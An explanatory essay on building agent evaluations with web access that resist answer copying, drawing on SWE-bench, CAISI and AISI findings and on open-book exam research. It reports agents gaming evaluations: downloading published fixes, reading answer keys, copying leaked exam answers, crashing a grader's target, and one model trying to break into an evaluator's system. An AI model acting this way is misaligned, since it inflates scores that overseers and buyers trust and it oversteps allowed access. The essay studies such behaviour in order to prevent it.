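# Designing open-resource evaluations that agents cannot pass by copying answers

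## Agents, benchmarks and open-book tests

An open-resource evaluation tests an AI agent while allowing it to search the web, install software or use other tools. An agent is an AI model that works in steps, issuing a command or search, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Developers, buyers and governments rely on these tests to judge which models are fit for real work. Because real work usually involves web access, many evaluators allow it during the test, but the agent can then find a published copy of the answers.

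In a software repair test, an evaluator gives an agent an old copy of a program with a known bug and asks it to fix the bug. Developers fixed that bug years ago and the corrected version is public, so the agent can download it and copy the fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reviewed records of its own past tests and found that OpenAI's model o3 had done this. In some runs, o3 downloaded the newest code from the code-hosting site GitHub. In others, it used pip, the usual installer for Python packages, to install the newest release and then read the source. CAISI had left internet access on because the agents needed pip to install packages that the tasks depend on.

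### One task, from prompt to score

Those tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. It contains 500 real repairs from twelve Python projects, nearly half of them from Django, a framework for building websites. One of the Django tasks is small enough to follow from start to finish.

Django checks new usernames against a pattern that is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The pattern used to be `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `$` was meant to match the end of the name. But in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted names that ended in one. Grosse pointed this out in the original bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in the two places where the pattern occurs.

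The only information the agent gets about the task is the text of the bug report and Django's code from before the repair (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The model works through a harness, or scaffold, which is software that carries its commands to a test machine and returns the results. The agent opens files, tries out a username or two, edits the pattern and stops. A grading program then applies the edit to the old code and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set already passed and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. The agent passes the task only if every test passes, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

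Grosse's report already suggested almost the same fix that Django's developers adopted. Some critics call such hints leaks, but Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often contain suggested fixes and a working programmer would read them too. Here, a leaked answer means a solution that the test taker can reach but that the test's designers did not intend to supply.

Model outputs vary, so evaluators usually run each task more than once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a trial and calculates that an agent with a 75% pass rate per trial will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. Some evaluators count a task as passed if any one of several trials succeeds, which makes it easier to pass by finding the answer by chance. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of finding the published repair in each trial will find it at least once in ten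 trials about 65% of the time.

The transcript of a trial records the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the test machine when the agent finishes. A flight-booking agent may write that it has made a booking, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. SWE-bench grades only the outcome. Django publishes the repaired line in its source code, so an agent can copy it and submit the same characters as an agent that worked out the fix itself. The grader passes both, and only the transcript shows that one of them ran a command to download the line.

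Two scores therefore need separate names. The pass rate is the share of tasks the agent passed by any route, and the solve rate is the share it passed with no sign of copying or other cheating. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute has begun to supplement its outcome statistics by reading transcripts.

### Why evaluators leave the web open

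Cutting off internet access would block many leaked answers and do little harm to some tasks, but in others it would also block resources that an honest agent needs. In CAISI's own tests, agents used the internet most often to install software packages, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In hacking challenges, they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles, as a human specialist would.

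The answers to some questions change over time, so a model cannot rely on what it learned in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who is currently president of the United States. A model without search may give an outdated name or invent one. Some benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, test search itself by requiring an agent to find obscure facts on the open web.

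A score on a closed test cannot be converted into a score on an open one, and the two can differ widely. Han and colleagues report that by August 2025, Grok 4 had scored 25.4% without search or tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions by subject experts, while a related system, Grok 4 Heavy, had scored 50.7% with web search. Part of that gap may come from a stronger system, part from honest research and part from copying, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

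Evaluators do not always agree on whether a benchmark is open-book. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while others ran it without. Its staff learned of the difference from transcripts that other evaluators had posted, since they found no clear instruction in the benchmark's documentation. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task when the aim is to see how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, but objects to access that changes what the score means. An evaluator has to settle which capability the test is meant to measure before deciding whether to allow internet access.

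### Contamination in training and during the test

Answers can reach a model in two ways, months apart. The first, training contamination, happens when test items are in the model's training data. OpenAI looked for it by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. In one result, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of the username bug task and produced details of the bug report and the exact change from `$` to `\Z`. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam; they may not memorise everything, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

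Search-time contamination happens while the test is running. Han and colleagues introduced the term for cases in which an agent's search returns material derived from the test itself, such as a copy of the question and its answer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) has since applied it to agents that search the web at length. The later Django release falls just outside this definition because it does not derive from the benchmark, which was itself built from Django's history. CAISI's wider term, solution contamination, covers both cases, as well as answers already on the test machine. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI's agents found one solution in a configuration file where someone had left it by accident.

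An agent can also learn from the test machine that an answer exists, even if the machine doesn't contain it. Jain describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program. The agent ran the installed copy of jq to reproduce the bug, but the bug did not appear because the machine had a later version in which it was already fixed. The agent concluded that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

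Fresh tasks protect only against training contamination. Suppose a model's training data end in January, a project's developers repair a bug in March, and an evaluator turns the repair into a task in April. The model cannot remember the repair, but an agent built on it can still look it up in May. Benchmarks like SWE-bench are especially exposed because the evaluator needs the human repair and its accompanying tests to build the task. If the project is public, the answer is public from the task's first day. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep collecting new bugs to limit contamination, which reduces what models can recall, but how the evaluator sets up the run still determines what agents can find.

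The history of SWE-bench Verified's recommended replacement bears this out. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and pointed developers to SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. But the copies of the code that came with Pro also contained later changes, including the repairs, as *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) recounts. An agent could read the answer in the project's own history, with the web switched off. (OpenAI has also since estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.)

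### Students and agents

Schools and universities have dealt with related problems for much longer. In an open-book exam, students may consult set texts, notes or the internet while they write. In *Open-book exams*, a review for the exam board AQA, Quentin (2022) notes that this format can resemble the workplace, where people find, combine and interpret information from several sources. It can also fail to show what students understand and remember unaided, and students may spend much of their time searching.

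Contract cheating means handing in work that someone else was asked or paid to produce. A bought essay may exist nowhere else, so software that compares essays with published sources has nothing to match. The marker has to judge from the finished work whether the student could have written it.

Proctoring means watching test takers, in person or by software, to deter or catch cheating. An invigilator walks the hall, while an online service may record the student's webcam and screen and flag behavior that looks suspicious. Both provide evidence of how the student worked, which graders cannot see from the answer sheet.

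Tests of students and tests of agents rely on the same inference. The examiner sees a piece of work, such as an essay or a software repair, and infers an ability that nobody can observe directly. If the student or agent took the work from elsewhere, that inference fails.

An evaluator can run an agent on the same task again from the same starting point, with the web closed, and compare the scores, as Jain did. Unlike a student resitting an exam, the agent won't remember its first attempt unless someone has stored a memory of it. The comparison is still noisy, because scores vary from run to run and the open web changes between runs.

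Evaluators can also keep a far fuller record of an agent than any proctor has of a student. But that record can miss answers the model recalls from training, because recall requires no search or other command. At most, it shows up in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI caught one such case by reading GPT-5.2's reasoning on another Django task, in which the model remembered roughly which release had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required.

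An evaluator can also give an agent an altered copy of the test. CAISI's *Background* mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, in which the tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so any pass shows that the agent took a shortcut. A school could not fairly give students such a test. Schools also have to ask whether a student knowingly broke the rules, because a penalty follows. For measurement purposes, CAISI asks only whether the way the agent passed defeated the evaluator's intent.

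### Counting a check's mistakes

Every method of catching copying, manual or automated, misses some copying and wrongly flags some honest work. Its sensitivity is the share of copying it catches, and its specificity is the share of honest work it clears.

Take an invented case in which an agent attempts 200 tasks once each and passes 100. In 10 of those 100 passes it copied; in the other 90 it did the work. A reviewer reads all 100 transcripts, with these results:

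| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copied | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent did the work | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The reviewer flags 8 of the 10 copied runs, a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 81 of the 90 honest runs, a specificity of 90%. Even so, 9 of the 17 flags are wrong, because honest runs far outnumber copied ones. If the agent had copied in only one of its 100 passes, the same reviewer would flag about ten honest runs and at most one copied run.

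The reviewer's mistakes affect the reported score. In this example, the agent passed 100 of 200 tasks (50%) but did the work itself on 90 (45%), so the uncorrected score is 5 points too high. An evaluator who counts every flagged run as a failure will report 83 solved tasks (41.5%), which is 3.5 points too low. If a second reader examined the 17 flagged runs and restored the 9 honest ones, the score would be 46%. The remaining error would come from the two copied runs that the first reviewer cleared.

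## When looking something up counts as copying

Evaluators must decide what a check should catch before they can measure its sensitivity or specificity. An open-resource evaluation lets agents look things up, so a lookup alone doesn't count as copying. Reading Python's documentation is ordinary work and downloading the finished repair is copying, but many lookups fall between the two. Evaluators have drawn the line in at least four places.

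### Four definitions

The narrowest definition is Han and colleagues' "search-time contamination", which covers only material derived from the evaluation set. An encyclopedia article that happens to contain the answer does not count, because it would exist without the test. Much of the checking is easy to automate, since a program can look for a benchmark's name in the web addresses that an agent retrieved. But the definition considers only what the search returned, so it applies even if the agent ignored the leaked page. It also leaves out leaks that matter, including later software releases and the write-ups, often with full solutions, that people posted after the hacking competitions from which Cybench takes its puzzles.

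CAISI calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the realistic setting would offer. A programmer facing a new bug cannot see how somebody else will later fix it, so using a later release of the program counts as contamination, wherever the agent finds it. But a realistic setting can also offer information that the evaluator wants to exclude. In CVE-Bench, an agent must write code that exploits a known software vulnerability. Real attackers can often find such code online, yet CAISI's prompt forbids agents to look for it. That ban therefore has to rest on what CAISI wants to measure rather than on realism.

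Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the overview of CAISI's findings, treat solution contamination as one kind of evaluation cheating, which they define as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Another kind is grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to exploit a particular flaw might instead crash the server by flooding it with traffic. Grader gaming is a serious problem, but it is not copying, because the agent has not obtained anyone's answer.

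*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating by conduct, as an action that is out of scope or against the rules, taken to reach a goal through a shortcut that the task should not permit. Failed attempts count. The label does not imply an intent to deceive, and when AISI asked models about such actions, they often described them as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. This definition is useful for judging whether an agent will stay within its limits at work, but less useful for interpreting scores. An agent that finds the answer by accident during a permitted search has done nothing out of scope, but its score is just as inflated as if it had searched for the answer deliberately.

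Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, start from the claim the evaluator wants to make. They argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needs that capability to pass. Where the information came from and whether a rule forbade using it matter only insofar as they affect whether the agent can skip the work. For anyone who relies on scores, this is the best starting point of the four. It leads to a simple definition of copying: passing an item by using a leaked answer in place of the intended capability. The drawback is that somebody has to say what the intended capability is, and people can disagree about that.

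### Exposure, use and credit

Read strictly, Shao and colleagues' requirement that the capability be necessary rules out any test with an answer within reach, even if the agent never looked for it. To judge a single run, they therefore want evidence that the test exposed a shortcut to the score, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result, so that the score overstates the capability.

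One of their examples comes from SWE-bench Pro. The task was to add support for importing a type of book data into the online catalog Open Library. The benchmark's builders had made the task from a public commit, which is a saved change to the code, and had included the commit's code number in the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.8 cloned the public repository, searched its history for the commit and checked out the finished files, and the grader accepted the result.

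If any of the three is missing, the score stands. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 long optimization tasks, includes a task on speeding up a hash join, a database operation that matches rows from two tables. The test machine held the expected number of matches and a checksum, so an agent could have returned those values without joining anything. The agent that Shao and colleagues examined did not read those values and wrote a real join. They also clear a run in which the agent reads a hidden file that has no effect on its submission, and one in which it copies exposed labels but receives no marks for them.

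Bad conduct and a misleading score can therefore occur separately. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. This was far worse than opening a public repository, but no information leaked and the model's score was not inflated.

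An agent can also follow every rule and still produce a misleading result. According to Shao and colleagues, the agent in the Open Library case broke no explicit rule. Rules usually list actions, and the same action can be honest work in one test and a substitute for it in another. Reading the files in a repository is a normal part of repairing software, but if one of those files is the finished repair, an agent that reads it no longer has to work out the repair itself. An agent can even avoid the intended work without opening a file. In a test case that Shao and colleagues constructed, the task was to work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. Code that assumed this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, and it looked like reasonable statistical modeling.

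They measure such inflation with a simple difference:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score obtained through the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. In the causal example, $G$ is 0.621. Often nobody has run the task without the shortcut, so a reviewer can show that the agent used the shortcut but not how much the agent gained from it.

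Some evaluators already treat copying as cheating even where no rule forbids it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles. In one condition they left the web tools on and gave no instruction against searching for solutions, but still classed a search for a puzzle's write-up as cheating. That makes sense for interpreting the score, but it is a harsh description of the agent, since nobody had told it not to search. "Copying" is a better word here because it describes how the agent passed without accusing it of anything.

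### Hard cases

The definitions agree about an agent that reads up on a general method and about one that finds a fact it was asked to find, but they differ on much else. The entries below apply each definition as written and are not rulings by its authors.

| Does it count? | Han and colleagues | CAISI | AISI | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about a general attack technique | No | No | No | No |
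| Following a write-up of the same puzzle | No | Yes | If out of scope | Yes |
| Finding the article behind a question | No | Depends on the job imitated | Depends on the rules | If the article does the work |
| Submitting a published sorting network | No | Depends on the job imitated | Only if the rules forbid it | Yes |
| Checking a correct answer against a leaked key | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
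| Recalling an answer from training | No | No | No | Outside their check |
| Finding a hidden fact on its original page | No | No | No | No |

Kouremetis and colleagues count a search for "RSA padding oracle attack", a general way of breaking one kind of encryption, as research, but they count a search for the name of a competition and puzzle together with the word "writeup" as cheating. After reading about the general attack, the agent still has to notice that it applies to the target and carry it out, while the write-up covers both steps. CAISI has moved toward a similar distinction. Its old CVE-Bench prompt barred agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability online. The new prompt lets them download and inspect the target's source code, which CAISI says human researchers often do, but still forbids looking up analyses of that vulnerability or code that exploits it.

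The difference between looking up a kind of problem and looking up a particular problem is a good first guide, but it can be small. Some puzzles are a textbook attack with new numbers, so a general article with working code leaves the agent little to do. Search terms are also imperfect evidence of copying. Kouremetis and colleagues flag a search that names the puzzle or competition, whether or not the agent then downloads a write-up. If an agent searches for a write-up, finds none and solves the puzzle itself, its pass is therefore counted as cheated, even though it only tried to copy.

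Question writers often work from a published article, which an agent may find. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* counts this as leakage even when the article does not give the answer, because it narrows the search. But the benefit is doubtful. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found such context without the answer for 115 questions and got 61.74% of them right. It got 84.37% right when its searches had turned up only links to benchmark-related sites. Agents may search more when a question is hard, so these figures do not show that the context did harm, but they suggest that finding it is much less useful than finding the answer.

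Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of research tasks, differs from the medical questions because the source paper can contain the analysis that the agent should produce. In a hand-labeled subset, Shao and colleagues found that runs closely matching the source paper averaged 0.850, against 0.403 for the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways too, so the gap of 0.447 is only a rough estimate of what copying added. Finding an article is research when it supplies facts and the question tests reasoning from them, but when the article already contains the reasoning, the agent can transcribe it.

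**The published sorting network.** A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that puts any input in order. Each comparator takes two values and sends the smaller to one output and the larger to the other. AutoLab asks for a network that sorts 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. The starting design uses 80, and the reference design uses 60, which Xu and colleagues describe as the known optimum. A small network is hard to find but easy to check, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any sixteen numbers.

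The agent submitted a published 60-comparator network and received full marks. Shao and colleagues found no sign that it had searched for a network itself. They took the task to be a test of searching for one, so they consider the run a clear case of exposure, use and credit. But Xu and colleagues' own description of the task allows an agent to beat the starting design either by reproducing layouts from the literature or by running a careful search. On that reading, the agent did what the task allowed, and the published network was not a leaked answer.

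Other parts of AutoLab support Shao and colleagues. Xu and colleagues built the benchmark to measure sustained improvement over hours of testing and revision, and they named this task `discover_sorting`. Writing out a known network shows neither persistence nor discovery. Xu and colleagues patch or remove tasks that an agent can solve without genuinely improving the target metric, but this safeguard would not have caught the problem, because 60 comparators is a genuine improvement on 80. The score accurately measures the network, but it is misleading to cite it as evidence that the agent can discover networks.

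**Checking against a leaked key.** Suppose an agent works out an answer, then opens a leaked key and finds that it was right. It would have scored the same without looking, so $G$ is zero for that question. But an agent that checks its correct answers will probably check its wrong ones too. If it can answer 60 of 100 questions unaided and finds the key to all of them, it can score 100 by copying the other 40. On Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues recorded the agent Sonar Deep Research calculating an answer, finding a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam and submitting that instead.

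An evaluator can give credit for the 60 if the transcript shows that the agent settled on its answers before it saw the key. Otherwise, the best evidence is a new run with the leak removed. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp after an improved check flagged 11 answers as unintended solutions. With the leaks blocked, 8 of the 11 were still correct. So the agents could reach most of those answers without the leaks, though they may not have done so the first time.

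In software repair, checking and copying are harder to separate. Shao and colleagues describe a run on Ansible, a tool for managing servers, in which the finished repair and its hidden tests were on the test machine. The agent ran those tests, then compared every source file it had changed with the finished version and confirmed that they were identical. An agent that can keep comparing its work with the finished repair can revise until it has removed all its mistakes, and there may be no answer from before the comparison to credit.

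None of the four definitions counts remembering an answer from training as copying. Han and colleagues and CAISI treat training contamination as a separate problem, and AISI's definition requires an action. The principle behind Shao and colleagues' definition does extend to recall, since a remembered answer makes the capability being tested unnecessary just as a downloaded one does. But when they tested their method on Frontier Science, they set aside three runs in which the agent had answered from memory without tools. This seems inconsistent with their treatment of the sorting network, where they mention no download and the agent may also have been working from memory.

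It is still practical to reserve "copying" for answers that an agent obtains during the test, since recall calls for different safeguards. Besides, everything a model knows without looking it up comes from training, and some of that knowledge, such as how an attack works, is part of being good at security, unlike the secret string that solves one particular puzzle.

BrowseComp and similar tests are meant to measure how well an agent looks things up, so an agent that finds an obscure fact on its original page has done what the designers wanted. Han and colleagues recommend such tests for search agents because ordinary knowledge benchmarks don't measure how well an agent searches and include many questions that a model can answer from what it already knows.

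Even these tests have an answer key, though. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and obtained the key itself. However brilliant that search was, the key existed only because somebody had written the test, and a user with an obscure question has no key for the agent to find. Han and colleagues' definition works well for a test of search because it permits the original page and excludes anything that derives from the benchmark.

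### Is finding the answer a skill?

There is a serious argument that evaluators should give credit for copying:

1. An evaluation is useful because it tells people how well an agent will do their work.
2. People want a correct result, and most do not mind whether the agent found it or produced it. A programmer whose bug already has a published fix would usually rather have that fix than a new one.
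3. Finding an existing solution takes skill. The agent has to search well, recognize a solution that fits and often adapt it.
4. So an agent that passes by finding a published solution has shown a skill that people want, and marking it as a failure would understate how useful it is.

The second premise is true of much everyday work, and there is a little evidence for the third. In CAISI's Cybench records, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent and more capable models, passed by finding solutions online, and they did so just four times between them. CAISI's warning that overly strict rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting also gives the conclusion some support.

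The best reply is that finding solutions is a skill, but a score earned that way may be a poor guide to performance on the job. NIST describes benchmark tasks as designed to correspond to real-world problems. People use the scores to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, many of which have no published solution. Almost every task in a benchmark built from old bugs or past competitions has already been solved by someone, so these benchmarks give far more weight to finding answers than most jobs would.

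An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that an agent can solve unaided, and $f$ its chance of finding a published solution to a task that it cannot solve, if one exists. If a share $q$ of tasks have published solutions, and these are no easier or harder than the others, its success rate is

$$s + (1-s)fq.$$

Agent A solves 40% of tasks unaided and finds half of the published solutions it needs. Agent B solves 60% unaided but finds only a tenth of those it needs. On a benchmark where every task has a published solution ($q = 1$), A scores 70% and B scores 64%. In a job where a tenth of tasks have a published solution ($q = 0.1$), A succeeds on 43% and B on about 60%. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would choose the wrong agent for this job. A is the better choice only if more than about 77% of the job's tasks have published solutions.

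The benchmark may not even be a good measure of how well an agent finds solutions. When a puzzle names its competition, the agent can simply search for that name plus "writeup", but a user's problem rarely comes with a label that leads straight to its solution. An agent could be very good at finding copies of benchmarks and mediocre at finding a usable fix in an old forum thread.

The argument does hold when the work consists largely of solved problems. A chip designer who needs a 16-input sorting network should get the published one, and an agent that spent hours looking for another would waste the designer's time. It also holds when an evaluation is meant to measure what someone could achieve with an agent and everything else available to them. If a government wants to know whether an agent could help an unskilled attacker break into unpatched servers, a test that excluded published attack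 code could underestimate the danger, because the attacker would have access to that code. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

In both situations, finding solutions is part of what the evaluator set out to measure. The argument fails when an evaluator reports a score as evidence that the agent can repair software or derive results and then, after discovering that the agent copied, defends the same score as evidence that it searches well.

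### What to declare before the test

To rule out that kind of switch, an evaluator should declare before the first run which capability the test should measure, which sources agents may use and which information they must do without. Shao and colleagues judge runs against a specification that includes all three, along with the scoring rule. CAISI wants benchmark developers to publish which tools and access an agent should have and which rules the prompt should state, so that different evaluators run the same test.

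The capability needs to be specific enough to settle a dispute. In the Open Library case, "diagnosing a fault and writing a repair without seeing the official one" would be specific enough, but "software engineering" would not, because it includes reusing existing code. The withheld information is best described by its content, because a list of addresses goes out of date. Han and colleagues found copies of restricted benchmarks that third parties had uploaded elsewhere, which a ban on the original page would not cover. Listing the permitted sources is just as important. If the declaration lists only what is forbidden, a cautious agent may avoid documentation that the evaluator would have allowed, and its score will then be too low.

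For the sorting network, a test of discovery could be declared like this:

- **Capability:** finding a small 16-input network by search.
- **Permitted:** software packages, and articles about search methods.
- **Withheld:** every published 16-input network with fewer than 80 comparators.

A test of practical engineering would need a different declaration:

- **Capability:** delivering the smallest correct network available.
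- **Permitted:** anything on the open web.
- **Withheld:** nothing except the grader's own files.

The run that Shao and colleagues examined would have the same 60 comparators and full marks under either declaration, but it would count as copying under the first and as a complete success under the second.

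## What open-book examinations measure

A right answer on a closed-book exam suggests that the test taker knew something, but when the internet is allowed, it may reflect knowledge, skill at searching or both. Researchers have compared open-book and closed-book exams for decades, and their results help show which questions still test what the examiner intended when sources are allowed.

### One exam before and after the switch

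In 2020 the pandemic forced Imperial College London to move an end-of-year exam for second-year medical students online. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compares the results with those of the year before. The 320 students in 2019 sat the exam without books. The 337 students in 2020 sat it remotely and unsupervised, with free use of the internet, journals and lecture notes. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions, mostly on basic science, and allowed about a minute per question. Staff had written the 2020 questions before the pandemic, for a closed-book exam.

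Two of the researchers sorted the questions by what students had to do to answer them. A recall question requires only a fact, such as which receptor a drug targets. The rest require students to show that they understand a concept or can apply it to something new. The table gives the average share of students who answered correctly.

| | Closed book, 2019 | Open internet, 2020 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
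| Recall | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 points |
| Understanding or application | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 points |

Davies and colleagues predicted that the internet would help most with recall, and they concluded that it did. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct answer rose about 2.9-fold for recall questions and 2.3-fold for the others. In percentage points, however, the two gains differ by only 1.7, and scores varied so much from question to question that this difference has a standard error of about 4 points. The median recall question rose by 18 points, and the median non-recall question by about 10. Recall may well have gained more, but it is clearer that both kinds of question became much easier.

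Davies and colleagues suggest two reasons why the application questions also became easier. Students could find some of the answers online. In addition, some students may have failed such questions in the closed exam only because they had forgotten a fact, and looking it up let them show that they could use it. The first effect makes the score a worse measure of application and the second makes it a better one, but examiners cannot tell the two apart from the marks alone.

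The average mark rose from 72.1% to 85.7% after the school opened the exam to the internet, but comparing two year groups cannot show that the internet caused the rise. The students were different, and only 16 questions were common to both exams. The 2020 students had six weeks' notice of the change and may have revised differently. Some may also have conferred, although the random question order made this harder. Davies and colleagues reply that admissions and teaching had hardly changed and that staff, judging each exam's difficulty separately, had arrived at the same pass mark. With more than 300 students a year, chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the size of the groups does not rule out the other explanations. When the same school opened its final-year exam to the internet, the median mark did not change.

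Evaluators of agents can avoid most of these problems by repeating the test with the web closed, as Jain did.

### Trials and reviews

Randomised trials come closer to that ideal. *Randomised controlled trial of students access to resources in an examination* (2021) describes medical students who sat multiple-choice exams both with and without resources. Their scores did not differ. A panel of experienced examiners had expected the resources to help, and had set the pass mark at 59% for the open exam and 47% for the closed one, so 34% of students passed the open exam and 71% passed the closed one. The panel's misjudgement is a good reason for evaluators to measure the effect of web access instead of adjusting scores by guesswork.

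In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 doctors to take a certification exam with or without UpToDate, an online medical reference work. The exam separated stronger from weaker doctors slightly better when they could use UpToDate, and the statistical analysis indicated that the exam measured the same ability either way. These results are reassuring, but they come from access to a single work that explains diseases and treatments. A doctor would not expect to find the exam's answer key there, but it could be on the open web.

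*Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 of the 4,192 studies its search found. Most comparisons of performance showed either no significant difference or better results in closed-book exams. One likely reason is that where students prepared differently, they tended to study more for the closed-book exam. Another is lack of practice, since only one of the performance studies reported that its students had taken open-book exams before. Open-book exams also took 10% to 60% longer in the three studies the review cites on exam time. The search ended in June 2013, so the review offers little evidence about students with today's search tools.

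Whether an exam format helps students learn is a separate question from whether it raises their marks. In *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, Permzadian and Cho (2025) combined 44 effects from 3,499 participants and found no significant overall difference between open-book and closed-book tests (g = −0.22, where g is the difference in standard deviations). They conclude that the formats are about equally effective, but the 95% interval, from −0.75 to 0.32, is also compatible with a substantial difference. Individual studies do find differences. For example, in *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes*, a field experiment, students who had taken closed-book practice tests later got 61% of related exam questions right, against 48% for those who had practised with open books.

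These findings on learning and revision matter to teachers but apply poorly to agents, which normally do not revise for a test or remember it afterwards. The work on questions, sources and time does apply to agents.

### The same essay with and without the play

Supporters of open-book exams often argue that they test higher-order skills, such as analysis, instead of memory. *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments* (Walland, 2025) examines a Cambridge drama exam for students of about 16, some of whom may bring in a clean copy of the play. The open-book and closed-book versions are otherwise almost identical, with the same essay questions, time per essay and mark scheme.

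Walland compared the marks of open-book and closed-book students for 17 combinations of region, year and question, allowing for age, gender, school and earlier results in literature. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. Open-book students scored about two marks out of 25 higher on three essay questions in India, while closed-book students scored higher by about the same amount on one in Thailand.

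Having the book seemed to change how students earned their marks. In a sample of 34 essays on Iago in *Othello*, those written with the play at hand contained 95 references to the text and quoted it at greater length, while those written without it contained 63. Assessors rated the student's use of the reference as good or excellent for 47% of the open-book references and 24% of the closed-book ones. Yet the open-book essays in this sample scored only about one mark more on average. With 17 essays in each group, chance could explain much of these differences.

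The closed-book version already rewarded interpretation, and the open-book version rewarded it in the same way, so allowing the book did not turn a test of memory into a test of analysis. Walland concludes that the skills an open-book exam tests depend on its questions, the permitted material and the time allowed. Similarly, connecting an agent to the web does not make a list of trivia questions a test of research.

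### Asking for application to supplied data

A common recommendation is to give test takers data and ask for a conclusion that depends on them. For example, test takers can look up anemia in a textbook, but they have to use the data to work out whether a particular patient has it. The results from Imperial suggest that internet access makes such questions easier, though perhaps by less than it does for recall questions.

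With agents, the evaluator should also check that the answer depends on the data. *RECON (2026)*, a benchmark of questions about long case files, did this by putting all 1,604 questions to three models without the files and dropping the 190 (nearly 12%) that at least two models answered correctly. Those questions appeared to test reading and reasoning, but a model could answer them from prior knowledge.

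To check whether finding the right sources makes a question trivial, evaluators can give those sources to the agent. *MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 162 questions that require an agent to combine web sources, including pictures and videos. The best agent answered 40.1% correctly when it had to search for itself and only 47.7% when the researchers gave it the correct sources, so the sources did not supply ready-made answers. Some of the remaining failures may reflect trouble reading images or video, so the score does not measure reasoning alone.

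Supplied data protect less against copying when they come from a published study, because the agent may find the study's analysis, as in Frontier Science.

### Keeping the answer out of the source texts

Davies and colleagues treat each open-book question as a search task and advise question writers to leave out the key terms. A question can describe a patient's symptoms without naming the disease, or give a hemoglobin value without calling the patient anemic, so that students have to work out what to search for. They also advise writers to try the obvious searches and read the results.

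Some evidence suggests that this kind of difficulty matters. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) combined 49 studies of tests taken with and without supervision. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on average when unsupervised, which the researchers attribute to cheating. The gap was significantly smaller for tests whose answers are hard to find online.

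Leaving out key terms works less well on agents than on students. A student who reads a list of symptoms may need several searches to find the name of the disease, whereas a model may recognize it at once. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, without any search tool, correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions at least once in four attempts, even though those questions describe obscure things indirectly. When several agents searched on a related version of the benchmark, more than half of their queries started from the model's own guesses rather than from anything they had retrieved. A high score on such a test therefore partly reflects what the model already knew.

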